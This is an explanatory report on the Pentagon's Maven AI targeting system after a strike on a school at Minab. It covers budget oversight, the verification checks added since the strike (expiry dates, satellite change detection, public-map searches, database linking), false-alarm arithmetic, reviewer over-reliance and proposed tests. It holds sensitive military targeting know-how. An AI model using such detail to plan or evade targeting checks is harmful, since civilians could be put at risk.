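The Pentagon also lacks a good way to tell whether its AI spending works. CSIS cites an April 2025 Government Accountability Office report that found the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan for connected command systems and had not set specific goals and tracked progress towards them. The services were duplicating one another's work, and few people knew the lessons from earlier experiments.

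Some lawmakers worry that expected savings from AI will be used to justify further cuts. House Appropriations Committee Democrats object to a provision in the House spending bill that would let Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI will save money. The provision would allow the cuts before anyone has shown that the software can do the work, though it doesn't single out intelligence analysts or civilian-harm staff.

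### What changed after Minab and the ship report

No public purchase, rule or budget line appears to have changed because of the Minab strike or the false report about the ship. Palantir added checks to Maven after the strike, but neither the company nor the Pentagon has published a contract or price for them. The Senate's proposed limit on Hegseth's travel money is a direct response to Minab, but it concerns the release of the investigation and had not become law. Colby proposed in April to restore 70 civilian-harm posts, which would be the most relevant staffing change, but the Pentagon has not announced a decision. Secret budgets could contain other changes, including money for the target databases.

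The removal of Claude, the largest known change to Maven's software this year, resulted from the contract dispute. The Pentagon decided to make Maven permanent after the strike, but Feinberg justified the decision by citing the need for faster, better-connected command.

On 22 September, four days after news reports on the Pentagon inquiry and the Chinese ship, Stanley described his priorities at the conference that Harper covered. He said of "tactical use cases" that "we're really good at that", and that his work was moving beyond them towards supply chains, so that the military could sustain a war for months or years.

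## Checks added since the strike and what they could catch

In 2024 CENTCOM used Maven's AI to find possible targets but not to verify them, according to Schuyler Moore, then the command's chief technology officer (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Moore also said that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off." The error at Minab was not obvious to anyone who relied on the target record. CENTCOM now reportedly uses AI to verify intelligence as well.

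### What CENTCOM and Palantir changed

The fullest account is *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 22 September. CENTCOM tightened how its staff review and refresh planned targets before a commander authorises a strike. It also gave analysts more open-source (publicly available) intelligence on what civilians are doing near a target.

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether people use a building for military or civilian purposes. According to a description that Erfan quotes, the new features also look for "factors that would disqualify a target".

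| Reported change | Basis | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter review of planned targets | Bloomberg, at second hand | The rules, including any age limit for intelligence |
| More open-source intelligence | Bloomberg, at second hand | Which sources staff use, and for which targets |
| New checks in Maven | Bloomberg, at second hand | Error rates and the date the checks came into use |
| People still choose and remove targets | Unnamed Pentagon officials | Whether a flag puts a strike on hold |
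| New doctrine on sharing target data, April | Unpublished document that Bloomberg saw | Any deadline for connecting the databases |

None of these changes appears in a published order or test report. Admiral Cooper testified only that the incident that prompted them "correlated" with an American attack. The Intercept reported that a ceasefire collapsed in July and American attacks resumed. Without dates for the changes, it is unclear whether the new checks were ready by then.

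Maven still can't correct the authoritative intelligence databases. If it flags a school and an officer takes the school off that day's target list, the record stays wrong until someone at the DIA changes it, and another planner could use the same entry a year later.

The public accounts don't explain how the new features work. Four fairly simple checks would fit the description.

### An expiry date

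An expiry check uses software to compare the age of the evidence behind each target record with the command's limit before a strike. The Minab record would easily have failed a check with a two-year limit.

But The New Arab reported that officers bypassed repeated warnings of this kind before the strike. A stronger warning would block a strike until a named person had looked at new evidence. Commanders would want an override for emergencies, and the software could record who used it.

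The record's date should also be that of the evidence, not the last review. Officials reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting the record, and each review could have restarted the expiry period. In *Oops we did it again*, dolos guesses that the database had one big rectangle around the whole compound and that analysts marked it "no change" after looking at recent images. If so, the record would have looked current despite being wrong. An expiry date also misses changes within the limit, such as a warehouse that became a shelter last month.

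Refreshing expired records takes a lot of work. Starting in 2017, American intelligence agencies updated their records on several thousand old targets in North Korea, according to Katrina Manson's June report for Bloomberg, which the Russian site InoSMI translated. Updating the critical information alone took more than a year, according to the report. Under a one-year limit, the first of those records would have expired again before staff finished the last.

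### Comparing old and new satellite images

Change-detection software first lines up two images so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. It corrects for light, season and camera angle, then measures the differences that remain. It groups the changed pixels into shapes, ignores the small ones and shows the rest to an analyst.

At Minab, the result would have depended on the date of the older image. The Washington Post dates the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. Software comparing a 2013 image with one from 2026 should have flagged both. But if the targeting staff were using an older image from about 2019, the software could have correctly found almost no change at the school.

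The older image should therefore date from when someone last confirmed what the building was for. Alternatively, software could compare a new image with the written description, which would require no older image. For example, a model trained to recognise playgrounds could flag one on a site listed as a naval facility. Maven's reported ability to help tell military from civilian buildings may work this way.

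Both methods can miss a change of use that doesn't alter a building's exterior. If an army moves out of a barracks and refugees move in, the roof looks the same. Both would also raise false alarms, because military bases can have football pitches too and often build new walls. Semafor reported that reviewers normally requested an image comparison only after noticing something odd, so the most useful change would be to run one on every fixed target. CENTCOM hasn't said whether it now does this.

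### Checking public maps and listings

This check starts with the coordinates of each aim point, the exact spot a weapon should hit. The software searches public maps and business listings for schools, clinics and similar places nearby, and compares what it finds with the target record. A person then resolves any conflict.

It would very probably have flagged the school, which was visible on Google Maps, according to a Guardian passage quoted by longform.social. Of the four checks, it seems the most likely to have shown an officer in February that the building was a school, rather than just that the file was old.

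The search distance would have to be chosen carefully. Reuters identified explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so a 300-metre search around an aim point inside the base would probably have found the school. That would usefully warn of civilians nearby, but an officer who saw the same warning on every target in the base might take it to mean only that there was a school next door. A 20-metre search would show that one aim point was on the school itself, but it could miss a school whose map pin was on the street outside.

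Public information can also be missing, out of date or false. A village school may not be on any map, and a listing may stay up after a school closes. Once Iran knows that American software checks public maps, it has a reason to label a missile storage site as a school. The Washington Post reported that the Minab school may still have had ties to the Guard's navy. A language model could wrongly treat those ties as evidence of military use.

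### Linking separate intelligence tools

To link two intelligence tools, engineers need a shared identifier for each site, such as its coordinates or its number in the DIA's database. When an analyst writes a note in one tool, the software finds the matching target record and alerts whoever maintains it. That person either accepts the note or explains why they rejected it.

With a link like this, the 2019 note about Minab could have reached the target record almost seven years before the strike. Manson reports, citing The New York Times, that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one person. If the note was equally clear, it would have been hard to dismiss. But if the alert gave only the number of the whole compound, the recipient might not have known which building the analyst meant.

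Links only pass on information that someone has already noticed and written down. They would not help identify a school that no analyst had looked at, or pass on a remark that nobody recorded.

The Pentagon seems to be moving in this direction, but slowly. In its April doctrine, it calls for standardised target data across the whole targeting system and warns against relying on local databases, but concedes that no single solution has emerged. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced several older data systems, but nobody has said whether the tool that held the 2019 note was one of them.

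### How many flags would be real

Any of these checks will flag some correct records, and these false alarms can outnumber the real errors caught. In an invented example, CENTCOM has 1,000 target records, 10 of them wrong, and a tool flags 90% of the wrong records and 5% of the correct ones.

True flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False flags: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50

Share of flags that are real: 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

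The tool is still very useful. Without it, a reviewer picking records at random would find an error 1% of the time. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking all 1,000 records takes 500 hours, while checking only the flagged ones takes about 29.

But about 85% of the flags are false. A reviewer who has opened ten harmless ones in a row will be tempted to dismiss the eleventh, which could point to a school. The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) gives a disputed figure of 20 seconds for some checks of Lavender's targets. At that rate, one person could clear every flag in the example in under 20 minutes without properly examining any of them.

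Adding checks increases the number of false alarms. Suppose CENTCOM ran four tools, each wrongly flagging 5% of correct records, and their mistakes were independent. At least one tool would then flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of the correct records, producing about 184 false alarms instead of 50. An expiry date could produce far more, because almost every record in a database that nobody has updated for years would be past its date.

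CENTCOM could make the tool less sensitive. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of correct records but caught 60% of the errors, nearly 40% of the flagged records would be wrong, but four wrong records would get through instead of one. A false alarm takes perhaps half an hour to check, while missing a school can lead to more than a hundred deaths, so it would be better to keep the extra alarms and pay for the staff to check them.

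### Whether another automated check helps

The details of the case support the argument of Semafor's sources that AI could have caught the error at Minab. The wall, the map entry and the listings could all be found, and a program can check every aim point on a long list, where human analysts might lose focus or run out of time.

The opposing argument is mostly about how people behave once they have the tool. Woodcock and Dorsey write that AI systems can "amplify and institutionalize existing failures" by changing the conditions in which people make judgments. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected warnings from Maven even before it had these features. Now that it has them, the expectation is more reasonable, and staff will more easily take the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

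The same ten errors show how both sides could be right. Assume that without the tool, ordinary checks catch half of them.

| How people work | Wrong records left, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No tool, and ordinary checks catch half of the errors | 5 |
| Reviewers examine flags carefully and catch 90% of the flagged errors, while ordinary checks still catch half of the rest | 1.4 |
| Reviewers rush the flags and catch half of the flagged errors, while nobody checks unflagged records | 5.5 |

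In the last case, CENTCOM would strike slightly more wrong targets than before, even with a tool that catches 90% of errors. These rates are also invented, but they show that the number of reviewers and the time they have can matter more than the quality of the software.

Commanders may use any time the software saves to find more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. Steven Feldstein, the former US diplomat, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use targeting systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. CSIS praises Maven for making it "quick and straightforward" to validate the labels that AI puts on images. Quick validation is fine for counting trucks but poorly suited to examining a possible school, which may require an analyst to open several images and call another agency.

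The new checks are probably worth having, especially the comparison with public maps, because the old process missed a school that anyone could find online. Targeting would be much safer if a flag stopped the strike by default and people kept checking records that had no flag.

### What evidence would decide

The most direct test would run the tool on old records with known errors. Testers could take target records as they stood in January 2026 and mix some that investigators have since found to be wrong with a larger number that analysts have newly confirmed. They would then count the errors the tool caught and the correct records it flagged.

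The images and maps would have to come from the same date as the records. Hundreds of articles now describe the Minab building as a bombed school, so a tool with access to today's internet would immediately find that it was a school, which would prove very little.

The test would also need to include many known errors. If a tool caught 9 out of 10, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 56%. If it caught 45 out of 50, the lower limit would be about 78%. Known errors may be easier to find than those still hidden in the database, so analysts would have to recheck a random sample of records from scratch. Testers should report results for each kind of error, because a tool that is excellent at spotting new walls may miss that a barracks now houses refugees.

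Settling the argument about reliance would require testing reviewers as well as the software. Two groups could check the same list under realistic time pressure, one with the tool and one without. The list should include errors that the tool misses. If the group with the tool overlooked more of those errors, the worry about reliance would be justified, and the Pentagon could see whether the errors that group caught elsewhere in the list made up for the ones it overlooked.

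Casualty figures are less helpful. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) links the rise in civilian deaths to Maven's early use in Somalia, but the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, which could explain the rise too.

The Pentagon may also have a legal reason to run such tests. Völkerrechtsblog argues that if a military uses AI to choose targets, its duty to verify them includes making sure the AI is accurate and reliable. The Pentagon has published no test of the new checks. The few staff left at its Civilian Protection Center would be well suited to help design one, but officials told The Intercept that those staff are not allowed to investigate the Minab strike.
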